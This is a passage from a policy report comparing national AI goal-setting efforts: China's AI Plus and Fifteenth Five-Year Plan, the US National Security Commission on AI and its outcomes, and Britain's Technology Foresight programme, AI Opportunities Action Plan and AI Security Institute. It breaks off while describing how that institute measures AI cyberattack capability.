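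*China's next five-year bet on AI*, written by Arcesati for the German research institute MERICS, cautions that the government's all-in embrace of AI does not guarantee success. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) expects the government to fall short even on a modest reading of the targets. Internet+ spread technology that already worked, such as mobile payments, and companies mostly needed money to find customers. But AI has to be adapted to each workplace. A hospital might need months or years to fit it to medical procedures, regulations and existing computer systems, and investors have to wait that long for a return. Yet venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and local governments were too indebted to make up the full difference.

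Some money has since come from elsewhere. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, reported in March 2026 that several large banks were aiming to increase their lending to innovative companies by about 30%, and that AI developers and chip makers had raised money on the stock market. Bank loans may suit established manufacturers better than start-ups with years of development ahead, because banks expect regular repayment. Provinces can also use cheap open models and avoid the cost of training their own. Li said that over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI by the end of 2025. That is a respectable start, but a factory could qualify with a single tool, so the figure does not show how close China is to its target.

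### AGI and safety in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 for the years to 2030, mentions AI 52 times. The 2021 plan mentioned it six times, according to a count by the economist Martin Chorzempa in the same collection. The new plan's AI chapters, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, repeat the AI Plus programme and add a national effort to share computing power, but set no target for AI adoption. Caixin described the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

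The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in one phrase, within a sentence that also covers agents and robots. The state will encourage "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the phrase has no date or budget. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The party's Politburo had told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to general AI, according to the headline of SMM's *Consolidate and Expand Development Advantages of New Energy Vehicles* (2023), but that was in a meeting summary.

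The Chinese term doesn't make clear what officials mean by it. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina collection, translates it as "general-purpose" AI, which describes how many uses a system has, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. But Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for the same passage. Costigan thinks the government wants researchers to pursue AGI without letting the whole industry depend on it. Her view is consistent with the fact that neither the AI Plus document nor the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, mentions AGI.

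The State Council set a safety target that outsiders can check, which was to have a first set of AI laws, regulations and security assessments in place by 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic media such as deepfakes and, in July 2023, on generative AI. The government roughly met the target, although it put off a comprehensive AI law. In the new five-year plan, it promises stronger registration of algorithms, more security assessments and risk management throughout an AI system's life, including early warning and emergency response.

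These rules are mostly about controlling information. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise to strengthen it could refer to preventing accidents, stopping attackers or keeping forbidden content off a chatbot. The AI Plus document covers the risks of opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, but neither that document nor the AI chapters of the five-year plan names a capability at which a company would have to stop development. Some senior scientists close to the government are nonetheless concerned about loss of human control, and Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

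### The experts who advise

Experts have several ways to reach the leadership besides Pan's committee. The Politburo holds study sessions at which an academic lectures and makes suggestions, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the one on AI in April 2025, according to a CSET translation of the official summary. The Chinese Academy of Engineering still makes forecasts, and China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) describes its list of nearly 300 technologies that the academy expects to become hotspots within five to ten years. These predictions are easy to meet, since a technology only needs to attract attention to count as a hotspot. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes.

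None of these bodies works like an American commission, which publishes a report under its members' names and lets them include their objections. The academicians' advice reached the public in 2017 as a State Council document, so readers cannot tell which proposals the government rejected. CAICT is in an awkward position because it measures an industry that its parent ministry is supposed to promote.

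Experts can still change policy. In April 2023 the cyberspace regulator proposed that developers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, a practically impossible requirement. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued three months later, contained many of the changes they had asked for.

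### Steering or endorsement

The plans may have steered China's AI industry, or they may mostly have endorsed what companies and provinces were already doing. Much of the evidence from 2017 fits the second explanation. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written within two weeks of the 2017 plan, describes AI conferences, start-ups and self-driving projects already crowding China's big cities. People often credit the plan for the rise in China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups, from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the State Council didn't publish it until late July 2017.

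Later events also suggest limits to what announcements can achieve. Venture funding fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, just after party leaders had launched AI Plus. DeepSeek, the company that restored the leadership's confidence, was a little-known start-up linked to a hedge fund, not one of the firms the science ministry had chosen in 2017.

The argument that the state steers AI development rests on purchases and subsidies. On this view, the government rarely needs to give orders because it makes its preferred choice the cheapest one. State companies and local governments rushed to buy AI after the 2017 plan and again after DeepSeek's success, partly to show support for the leadership's priorities. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, describes in the DigiChina collection how the state now influences private firms. The finance ministry has proposed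 a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public tenders, and some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the new five-year plan was final, because public customers increasingly required it.

The state probably had more influence on where the money went than on whether China developed strong AI. Inland AI parks and the switch to domestic chips are hard to explain without the state. The rise of capable Chinese models is easier to explain by large companies, good engineers and a home market closed to most foreign rivals, though the state closed that market. A better test would compare fields that the plan named with similar ones it left out, before and after 2017.

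The government's ability to hold companies back is easier to show. During the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022, it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, and fined Alibaba, one of its chosen AI companies, $2.8 billion. Singer thinks investors stayed away in 2025 partly because they remembered this.

### The four questions under one party

China's targets look more specific than those of any other government covered so far, but few are easy to check. The targets in yuan depend on a changing definition, and the 90% target has no stated base. The legal target for 2025 and the industry ministry's technical measures were clearer.

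The goals have not faced a change of government, because the Communist Party has ruled throughout and Xi has led it since 2012. They have, however, survived large changes in policy. The government encouraged AI companies until 2020, cracked down on technology firms, and then loosened its rules after ChatGPT. The science ministry lost its leading role to the cyberspace regulator, which later lost influence to the planning ministry. The 2030 goal may have lasted because it was broad enough for each ministry to adapt.

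The state backs the goals with plenty of money through state funds, public purchasing, subsidies and bank loans. Law plays a smaller part. The national legislature adopts the five-year plans, while the 2017 plan and AI Plus are instructions from the State Council to ministries and provinces. Those bodies have to show their superiors that they are carrying out the instructions.

It is harder to tell whether anyone beyond the planners accepted the goals. The government describes its new five-year plan as a "shared program of action" for all the country's people. In 2017 the State Council told officials to use the media to make AI development a consensus throughout society, and in 2025 it again called for propaganda to build such a consensus. The government builds this agreement after it has published the goals. Provincial leaders then declare their support in public, a practice called *biaotai*.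 Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong holding special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions on AI.

Such declarations are weak evidence of what the officials think, because officials cannot realistically refuse to make them. An objective is shared only if somebody could have rejected it. Many Chinese companies and citizens may sincerely want what the plans promise, and the premier held a meeting in February 2026 to collect opinions on the draft five-year plan, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In 2023, scholars and companies also argued openly about how to regulate generative AI, and a regulation changed as a result. But nobody in that debate could campaign against the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 or form a party to replace it.

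## The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018, about a year after China's State Council published its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission started work in March 2019, published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. It had no power over any agency or company, but it gave Congress goals with deadlines, cost estimates and draft laws, and Congress passed some of the laws. The commission had public opponents, one of whom sued it and won.

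### Fifteen commissioners

Congress set up the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The mandate covered research funding, the workforce, international competition, military risks and ethics. According to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), members of Congress nominated 12 of the commissioners, the Defense Department two and the Commerce Department one.

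Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. Four members held senior jobs at companies that competed for government cloud computing contracts: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The others included university and laboratory researchers, a venture capitalist, and the head of In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. Unlike the automation commission of 1964, the NSCAI had no member from a trade union or a civil rights group.

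The commission's charter provided for about $5 million a year and 26 staff. Government departments lent more people, including serving military officers, and Bajraktari thanked them for it in *Letter from the Executive Director*. The outside contributors included two scholars who had studied why commissions fail, Christopher Kirchhoff and Amy Zegart.

### Draft laws on the NDAA's timetable

The NSCAI sent Congress proposals throughout its work, whereas many commissions publish a single report after a year or two. In the preface to its *Final Report*, the commissioners compare judging AI at a single moment to trying "to catch lightning in a bottle". They issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two quarterly memos between those two.

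NSCAI's first two memos of 2020 were well timed for the NDAA. Committees in both chambers write most of the act in the spring and summer, so a proposal that arrives in the autumn may have to wait another year. The *First Quarter Recommendations* came out in March with steps that Congress could take soon, and the second memo followed in July. For the final report, the staff drafted bill text for Congress and executive orders for the president.

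The commission also had allies on the House and Senate armed services committees, whose leaders had nominated four of its members. Schmidt owed his seat to Representative Mac Thornberry, for whom the NDAA for 2021 was named. By the commission's own count, that act included 19 of the commission's recommendations. One directed the Pentagon to bring in more AI specialists from technology companies through an existing exchange programme. Another made the head of the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

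The commission set aside about six months after its final report for lobbying. According to Defense Daily, its executive director, Bajraktari, told reporters he hoped agencies would carry out some of the "low-hanging fruit" in that time, and left the bigger proposals to the White House and Congress.

### The goals of March 2021

The final report ran to 756 pages and included a table of recommended funding for each agency. The amounts ranged from $1 billion for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to $1 million for the State Department to track public opinion (Washington Times, 2021). Three goals matter most here, and their deadlines have passed or their results are visible.

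The first goal was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. As Schmidt and Work described it in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, this roughly meant shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood digital tools, and faster purchasing and budgeting. The armed forces now use AI, and Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions confirmed use in operations in Venezuela and Iran. But a few operations do not show that a department with millions of employees is ready. In a report card on defence technology generally, the Reagan Foundation (2026) still blamed poor coordination, funding and procurement for slow progress. In 2026 a presidential memorandum again made faster adoption of AI in defence and intelligence a priority, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*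 (2026). The goal was probably met in part, but without a published test of readiness nobody can say how far.

The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to spend perhaps $35 billion on factories at home. They worried that a single plant in Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips. In August 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Two months later the government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them; the commission had proposed selective export controls in 2020. By most estimates China's best factories were still about two generations behind in the mid-2020s, so the goal was roughly met. Much of that lead belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, though, and many others also called for the subsidies. Members of both parties had introduced a bill for them in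 June 2020, and a chip shortage that stopped car production helped their case.

The third goal was the easiest to check. The commissioners wanted the government to spend $2 billion on non-defence AI research in 2022 and then double the sum annually, so that it reached $32 billion in 2026. At that level it would be close to federal spending on biomedical research, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. They also wanted a new National Technology Foundation to distribute some of the money.

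Congress did not follow the schedule. In May 2024, when annual spending should have reached $8 billion, it was still only a few billion. The Senate AI Working Group's bipartisan *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopted the $32 billion figure but replaced the deadline with "as soon as possible". The target was very ambitious, at more than three times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science. The commission's method was also poorly suited to reaching the target, because an NDAA can create an office or authorise a programme, but separate appropriations bills, written by other committees, provide the money.

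### 190 laws or 20%

Two figures circulate for how much of the commission's advice the government followed, and they give very different impressions.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, is wrong that Congress wrote the commission's recommendations into more than 190 laws in 2021 alone, a finding it credits to Wired. Congress passed well under 190 laws on all subjects that year, including bills left over from the previous Congress. The Congress that met in January 2021 had passed only 81 by the time the president signed its defence act in late December. The Wired article, as reposted on a blog, does not include the figure and says that the United States has few laws specifically about AI. Someone may have counted separate provisions, or proposals in bills that had not passed.

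The other figure is that Congress or the executive branch had carried out about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024. People usually attribute it to the report that the bipartisan House task force on AI published that month. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a recommendation. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* counted more than 60 in the final report, and 20% of 60 is 12, fewer than the 19 that Congress had already adopted from the earlier memos. So the House figure either leaves out the early proposals or uses a much longer list. The total attributed to the House count is 543, 20% of which is about 109. A list that long must include many small administrative steps.

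Neither figure is directly comparable with Tama's rates for agenda commissions (31% adopted fully and 17% in part), because those rates cover only the most prominent recommendations over two years. A closer comparison is the status, as of March 2023, of the six main proposals in the letter by Schmidt and Work.

| Proposal | Outcome within two years |
|---|---|
| A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House | Not adopted |
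| A Digital Service Academy | Not adopted |
| A civilian reserve of technology specialists | Not adopted |
| About $35 billion for chip factories | Adopted fully |
| $40 billion for AI research | Adopted in part: Congress authorised more science spending, but far less for AI |
| Better science education and skilled immigration | Adopted in part: more money for education, no immigration reform |

The government acted on three of the six proposals, one fully and two partly. This is close to the half that Tama and Kirchhoff had told the commission to expect. However, six proposals are too few to prove much, and a stricter judge might count the two partial cases as failures. The commission may have done about as well as other agenda commissions, although the 20% figure makes it look much less successful.

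Some of the claimed successes are also doubtful. The commission's spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission published anything. The Biden administration dropped that version and opened a different bureau in 2022.

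### A computing resource and an academy

Few academic researchers can afford the computers and data needed to train large AI models. In March 2020 the commission proposed a National AI Research Resource to give them access, starting with a task force and a pilot programme. Researchers at Stanford University called for something similar at about the same time. Congress ordered the task force in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, and in January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing power donated by companies.

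The commission got the study and pilot it had asked for, but no dedicated law yet establishes the permanent resource. FedScoop reports on a draft bill that would do so. FedScoop describes the resource as "a product of the Biden administration", but Congress had ordered the task force before Biden took office.

In its July memo, NSCAI (2020) suggested an academy to train technology staff for the government "from the ground up". It would be an accredited university whose students received a subsidised education and then owed the government some years of work, as at the military academies. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to using AI for national security. The commission's staff drafted a bill, but five years later the United States still had no such university.

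The government most likely refused the academy because of cost and delay. A university needs a campus, teachers and accreditation before it can admit anyone, and the academy's first graduates would have entered government around the end of the decade, long after the 2025 deadline for readiness. In the same memo, the commission recommended expanding scholarships for students who agree to work for the government. That option was cheaper and faster, which may have made the academy easier to refuse. Both cases fit the earlier suspicion that governments prefer small requests.

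### What the commission forecast

The commissioners thought AI would transform society, but mainly through the spread of technology that already existed. In the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), they compare AI to electricity and say that it "will reorganize the world", which would make it transformative AI by the definition used here. But they also describe some current systems as "narrow and brittle" and expect many of the most important effects to come from putting existing algorithms to work, some of them more than a decade old. They expected the hard part to be adapting data, equipment and organisations.

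OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject, in June 2020. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, 20 months after the commission reported. It changed budgets, company strategies and government plans within months, and few officials had prepared for it. The commissioners now look too confident in having written that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise" and that people could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences for security.

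The commissioners did better on military matters. They expected cheap, lethal drones to become common, as soon happened in the war in Ukraine. Their warnings about AI-assisted hacking and faked video have also held up. They were right that computing costs at the frontier would rise, and Schmidt and Work worried that only a few large companies and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. Their warning that China "could" become the leading AI power within a decade is hard to score because they gave no probability and almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

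The commission's advice did not depend much on general AI. Chip factories and trained staff would be useful whether or not a machine ever matched people at most work, so a mistake about the pace of progress did less damage here than to Japan's Fifth Generation project. (In 2024 another body that advises Congress did put AGI first and proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire it, MeriTalk reported.) But the commission's advice gave the government little to draw on when general-purpose systems arrived early. Its main proposals were about getting more AI into government, but a country also needs to know what to do if AI improves faster than its institutions can adapt.

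### The commissioners' business interests

Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the technology industry, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" that could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. She had helped organise protests at Google against its work on a Pentagon drone project. Her charge had some basis, since the commission wanted the Pentagon to build an AI platform on the services of approved cloud companies and to use commercial AI for administrative work. Schmidt had also invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor.

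Bajraktari replied that most of the commissioners came from outside the technology industry, that legislators and agencies had chosen them, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Schmidt's spokesperson said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. The draft lists the chapters as the foundations of future defence and AI innovation. Abstaining from the final vote does little about any influence a member had on earlier drafts.

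It is hard to show that commissioners' conflicts of interest changed the advice. Independent experts might also have told the Pentagon to buy cloud services rather than build its own, and the people who understand cloud computing best usually work for companies that sell it. A better test is what the commission asked of the companies represented on it. Export controls would cost chip makers money, but no chip maker had a seat. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the commission had failed to recommend comprehensive privacy legislation, which would have affected Google and Amazon directly. The commissioners did want formal privacy and civil liberties assessments for AI systems involving Americans, but the burden of those would fall mostly on government agencies.

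### The closed meetings

EPIC also asked for the commission's records and for notice of its meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to open their meetings. In December 2019 a judge ruled that the commission was an agency and had to release records. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 the judge ruled that the commission was both and had to hold open meetings.

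By then the commission had received more than 200 briefings and issued its first set of recommendations, most of which Congress put into the NDAA for 2021. The public could therefore watch the commissioners discuss the final report but had not seen them develop the proposals that became law fastest. Many briefings were classified, so some secrecy was unavoidable, but this did not justify closing every meeting.

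In the final report's preface, the commissioners list transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They cite five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released documents and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but they do not mention the court's ruling. The commission did operate openly in its last year. EPIC also obtained the members' ethics forms, but the details were blacked out, so the lawsuit did not settle the argument about conflicts of interest.

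### Competition with China

Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States must win an AI competition that was "intensifying strategic competition with China". Winters thought this framing reduced the advice to adopting AI as fast as possible to avoid losing. Other critics feared an arms race like the nuclear one. The Batch liked much of the report but opposed its support for fully autonomous weapons. O'Brien of the Associated Press noted that Google had avoided AI weapons on ethical grounds.

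The commissioners answered that rivalry and restraint were compatible. They would allow autonomous weapons only when a commander had authorised their use and international law permitted it. The draft quotes a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". They also thought that delay would eventually leave soldiers facing enemies with better tools. Three days before the final version appeared, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), which advises governments, urged the commission to pursue a policy that reflected democratic values. The final letter describes the contest as one over values as well as power. Bajraktari told Wired that America's use of the technology set it apart from China.

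Competition with China also gave the commission a reason for urgency, which most agenda commissions lack. The commissioners noted that a computer's victory over a human Go champion had shocked other countries into action, but not the United States. Competition with a foreign rival could persuade both parties that waiting was dangerous, even without a war or terrorist attack to force reform. The rivalry probably helped the chip subsidies pass.

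Staying ahead of China is a poor goal for judging policy. Each government can cite the other's plans as a reason to speed up, as the commissioners did with China's 2030 target, and they cannot both lead. Under this goal, a safety rule that slows the leading country counts as a loss even if it prevents an accident. A goal such as training a certain number of government engineers has neither problem.

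### The four questions

The commission set a research funding target for each year, one of the easiest goals in this report to check, and the government missed it by a wide margin. The commission also gave a rough cost for the chip subsidies. It set a date for being "AI-ready", but there was no agreed test for that, and its goal of leading China had no date or agreed test.

The commissioners reached consensus on the final report, members of both parties accepted its general direction, and the Senate working group adopted its $32 billion figure. This comes closer to a shared objective than anything the goals commissions of the 1960s achieved, though the senators who endorsed the figure did not persuade their colleagues to fund it.

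The policy direction also continued through two changes of president. Congress adopted the first proposals under Donald Trump and the chip subsidies under Joe Biden, and Trump's second administration again pressed for military adoption of AI. The proposals in the NDAA had the force of law, and the chip factories had both legal backing and funding, but the research target had neither an appropriation nor a binding schedule.

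### The private successor

Four days after the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit to continue the commission's work. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Work joined its board. The project took its name and model from the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956, under Henry Kissinger's direction, to propose national priorities. It set up panels on defence, intelligence, the economy and society. It also holds an annual AI exhibition in Washington. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) includes a picture of Schmidt at the exhibition.

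A private successor can keep pressing for a commission's ideas after the commission disbands. The 9/11 commissioners also did this, but Schmidt's project is a permanent organisation with a much wider subject. It is also less accountable than the commission was. Legislators do not choose its members, and the open-meetings law that EPIC used against the commission does not apply to a private group like this one, which Schmidt's foundation helped create. The project can still publish sound analysis, and anyone may ignore it, but Congress has no say in which goals it promotes.

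## The United Kingdom's foresight programme, AI action plan and AI Security Institute

The US commission on AI closed in 2021, and a private group took over its ideas. British governments have kept this kind of advice closer to the state, in three different forms. In the 1990s a Conservative government asked thousands of experts to agree on priorities for research. In 2024 a new Labour government asked one entrepreneur to write a plan for AI. Since 2023 the government's AI Security Institute has tested the most capable AI models and published estimates of how fast they are improving.

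### Fifteen panels and a survey

After the 1992 election, the government created an Office of Science and Technology to get more value from public research. The office controlled less than a quarter of the research money and the ministries kept the rest, so it had to rely on influence. One way it did this was through Technology Foresight, a programme the government announced in 1993. Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan, who evaluated the programme, tell its history in lecture notes published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. Officials originally wanted a ranked list of promising technologies and also hoped to bring researchers and companies together.

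The office set up 15 panels for sectors such as energy, chemicals and financial services. The organisers asked experts to name other experts, to reach beyond the government's usual advisers. This produced 6,000 names, and further nominations brought the total to about 10,000. Nearly 300 people, mainly from industry, sat on the panels without pay. The organisers had told them to expect about a day's work a month, but some chairmen worked every weekend because ministers wanted results in time for a strategy paper in May 1995.

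Every panel had to run a Delphi survey, the method Japan had used since 1971. The health panel wrote its survey statements in a single afternoon, admitted that they were poor and relied on its own questionnaire instead. The financial services panel went through at least three drafts of its statements and used the answers extensively. But the second-round results reached the panels only after they had chosen their priorities, so the experts' revised answers had little effect on the advice.

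The panels made about 360 recommendations. Officials then asked the programme's steering group to pick a few "super-priorities", but its members refused, saying they did not know enough to compare sectors. They instead named 27 general areas, including catalysis and communicating with machines. These were so broad that they covered much of the research already under way.

### Whether the contacts mattered more than the forecasts

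The government set aside £30 million for joint projects between companies and researchers on Foresight priorities. It funded 24 of more than 500 proposals, and private partners added £64 million. The government also claimed that Foresight had a much larger effect on the research councils, which award public research grants. An official estimate in 1997 put 54% of their spending in line with Foresight priorities. The priorities were so broad that this was easy to achieve, and Georghiou and Keenan report a widespread belief that the councils had relabelled projects they would have funded anyway. *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review for MPs by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, also found that most of this spending would probably have happened regardless and that Foresight had made only a marginal difference.

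Leaving a subject off the list may have had a stronger effect. The MPs' advisers found that nanotechnology's absence from the priorities seemed to ruin researchers' chances of funding. They also warned that tying funds to the original list fixed the agenda as it stood in 1994 or earlier. A similar list for AI would go out of date much faster.

The reviewers agreed that the programme's main success was the contacts it created between academics and industrialists, and between companies in different fields. But the evidence for this is mostly participants' opinions and counts of activity, such as the roughly 600 events that the organisers held between 1995 and 1998. The government's criteria for judging the programme, which a minister explained in 1996, included the number of people involved and the scale of networking, according to *Technology Foresight Programme* in Hansard, the parliamentary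 record. These measures show that people met, but not that the meetings led to products or discoveries. Neither evaluation could test the forecasts, which looked 10 to 20 years ahead.

Georghiou and Keenan were also not entirely independent, because their Manchester research institute had helped design the survey, and they did the evaluation on what they call a "shoestring budget". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had asked for an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before any repeat. The government had only partial evaluations when it started a second round in 1999. The first round had cost over £6 million in staff and consultants, and the participants' unpaid time was probably worth more.

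The strongest argument for the programme is that it helped scientists argue for funding. Labour reviewed all public spending after it won the 1997 election, and science received a large increase. Georghiou and Keenan think it helped that scientists could tell the Treasury they had already set priorities. This is plausible, although the new government might have raised the science budget anyway.

The second round had no Delphi survey, and its organisers put less weight on setting priorities. At a Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) debate that July, some speakers credited Foresight with securing Britain's first funds for work on solar cells, but others said it had failed to address the big issues. The programme had survived a change of ruling party, but the second round ended early, mainly because a new chief scientist took office (Rader 2003, *Review and Analysis of National Foresight*).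 From then on, the programme studied a few topics in depth.

### One adviser and 50 recommendations

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Labour commissioned Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the government. He was the only commissioner and had about six months. The government published his plan, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, on January 13, 2025. It made 50 recommendations for growing the AI industry and spreading AI through the economy and public services.

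The government published its response the same day. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and Government Response published*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts 48 recommendations that ministers accepted and two that they accepted in part. *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, by the law firm Wiggin, gives the number accepted as 47. Either figure is far above the adoption rate of a typical American agenda commission, but the comparison makes the plan look more successful than it was. Ministers had chosen the adviser and could discuss his draft with him, so he had little reason to propose what they would refuse. Their acceptance shows that the plan suited the government, but not whether the opposition agreed with it.

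### Progress on the targets

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published a year after the plan itself, reports that ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The prime minister's own data science team built the public dashboard that tracks them, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the result "a solid C" or perhaps a B minus, and found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The government was still discussing, for example, a scheme that would let companies try out, under supervision, AI products that existing rules would otherwise block.

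The target for public computing capacity is the easiest to check. Clifford wanted the government to increase capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The government measures it in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second.

| Year | Public AI computing capacity |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 exaflops |
| 2025 | 21 exaflops |
| 2030 (target) | 420 exaflops |

The target is 20 times the 2025 capacity, which is harder to reach than 20 times the 2024 capacity because capacity grew tenfold in 2025. Reaching it would require growth of about 82% a year. The 2025 increase came mostly from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the government switched on that July. The previous Conservative government had announced the machine in 2023, so the plan contributed little to that increase. The government has since committed £2 billion to the expansion, and in January 2026 it promised to increase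 the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputer sixfold by that spring.

Several other totals look better than they are. The government wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and reported more than a million courses delivered in the first year. But one worker can take several courses, and a short online course may teach very little. The government also credited five "AI Growth Zones", areas where data centres get easier planning and access to electricity, with £28.2 billion of investment. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) casts doubt on such figures. The government had announced up to £20 billion for the zone in north-east England, but after a freedom of information request, officials explained that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026), by EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on that study,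 reports that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

Some of the funding has been secured. The British Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* reports that banks and public lenders agreed a £300 million package for the Scottish zone in August 2026, with a state guarantee covering £202 million. Counting signed financing deals and working data centres would be a good test of the other zones.

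### Who had a say in the plan

Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, including AI companies. Critics could therefore object that he was advising on public support for an industry in which he had a stake. As the plan's sole author, he could not abstain as the two American commissioners did from chapters, and nobody else signed the plan or could publish a dissent. In Clifford's defence, people who have built technology companies know what such companies lack, he worked unpaid, and the government was open about his background. However, EuropeanPowell complains that the government did not disclose whom he met while writing the plan, so outsiders cannot judge how widely he consulted.

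The evidence on ministers' own meetings is better. In the study of the Growth Zones, businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met trade unions two working days before the plan came out, too late to change much. Spotlight on Corruption also criticises the government for creating the zones without a national public consultation. The percentage alone does not prove that companies wrote the policy, since ministers would naturally talk mostly to builders and power companies about data centres. But residents who will live beside the data centres and pay for electricity from the same grid had a claim to be heard before the government chose the sites.

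After ministers had settled the plan's goals, the government involved a slightly wider group of people. In January 2026 it announced a unit to study AI's effect on work, with an expert panel from business and the unions. That October the Treasury promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### The plan under a new prime minister

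Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the science and technology department, which had run the AI action plan. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes technology policy as scattered across government. But Burnham also let Kanishka Narayan attend cabinet, the first AI minister to do so, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). He set up an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. In November the growth minister confirmed that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

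The building programme outlasted both the prime minister who endorsed it and the department that ran it. This is a weaker test of its durability than an election would be, because Burnham and Starmer belong to the same party.

### How the AI Security Institute measures AI

Unlike the panels and Clifford, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests the technology itself. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models. The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review.

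One of its series tracks how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the researchers explain the method:

1. They collect tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system.
2. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert. For over a third of the tasks they timed real experts, and for the rest they asked experts to estimate.
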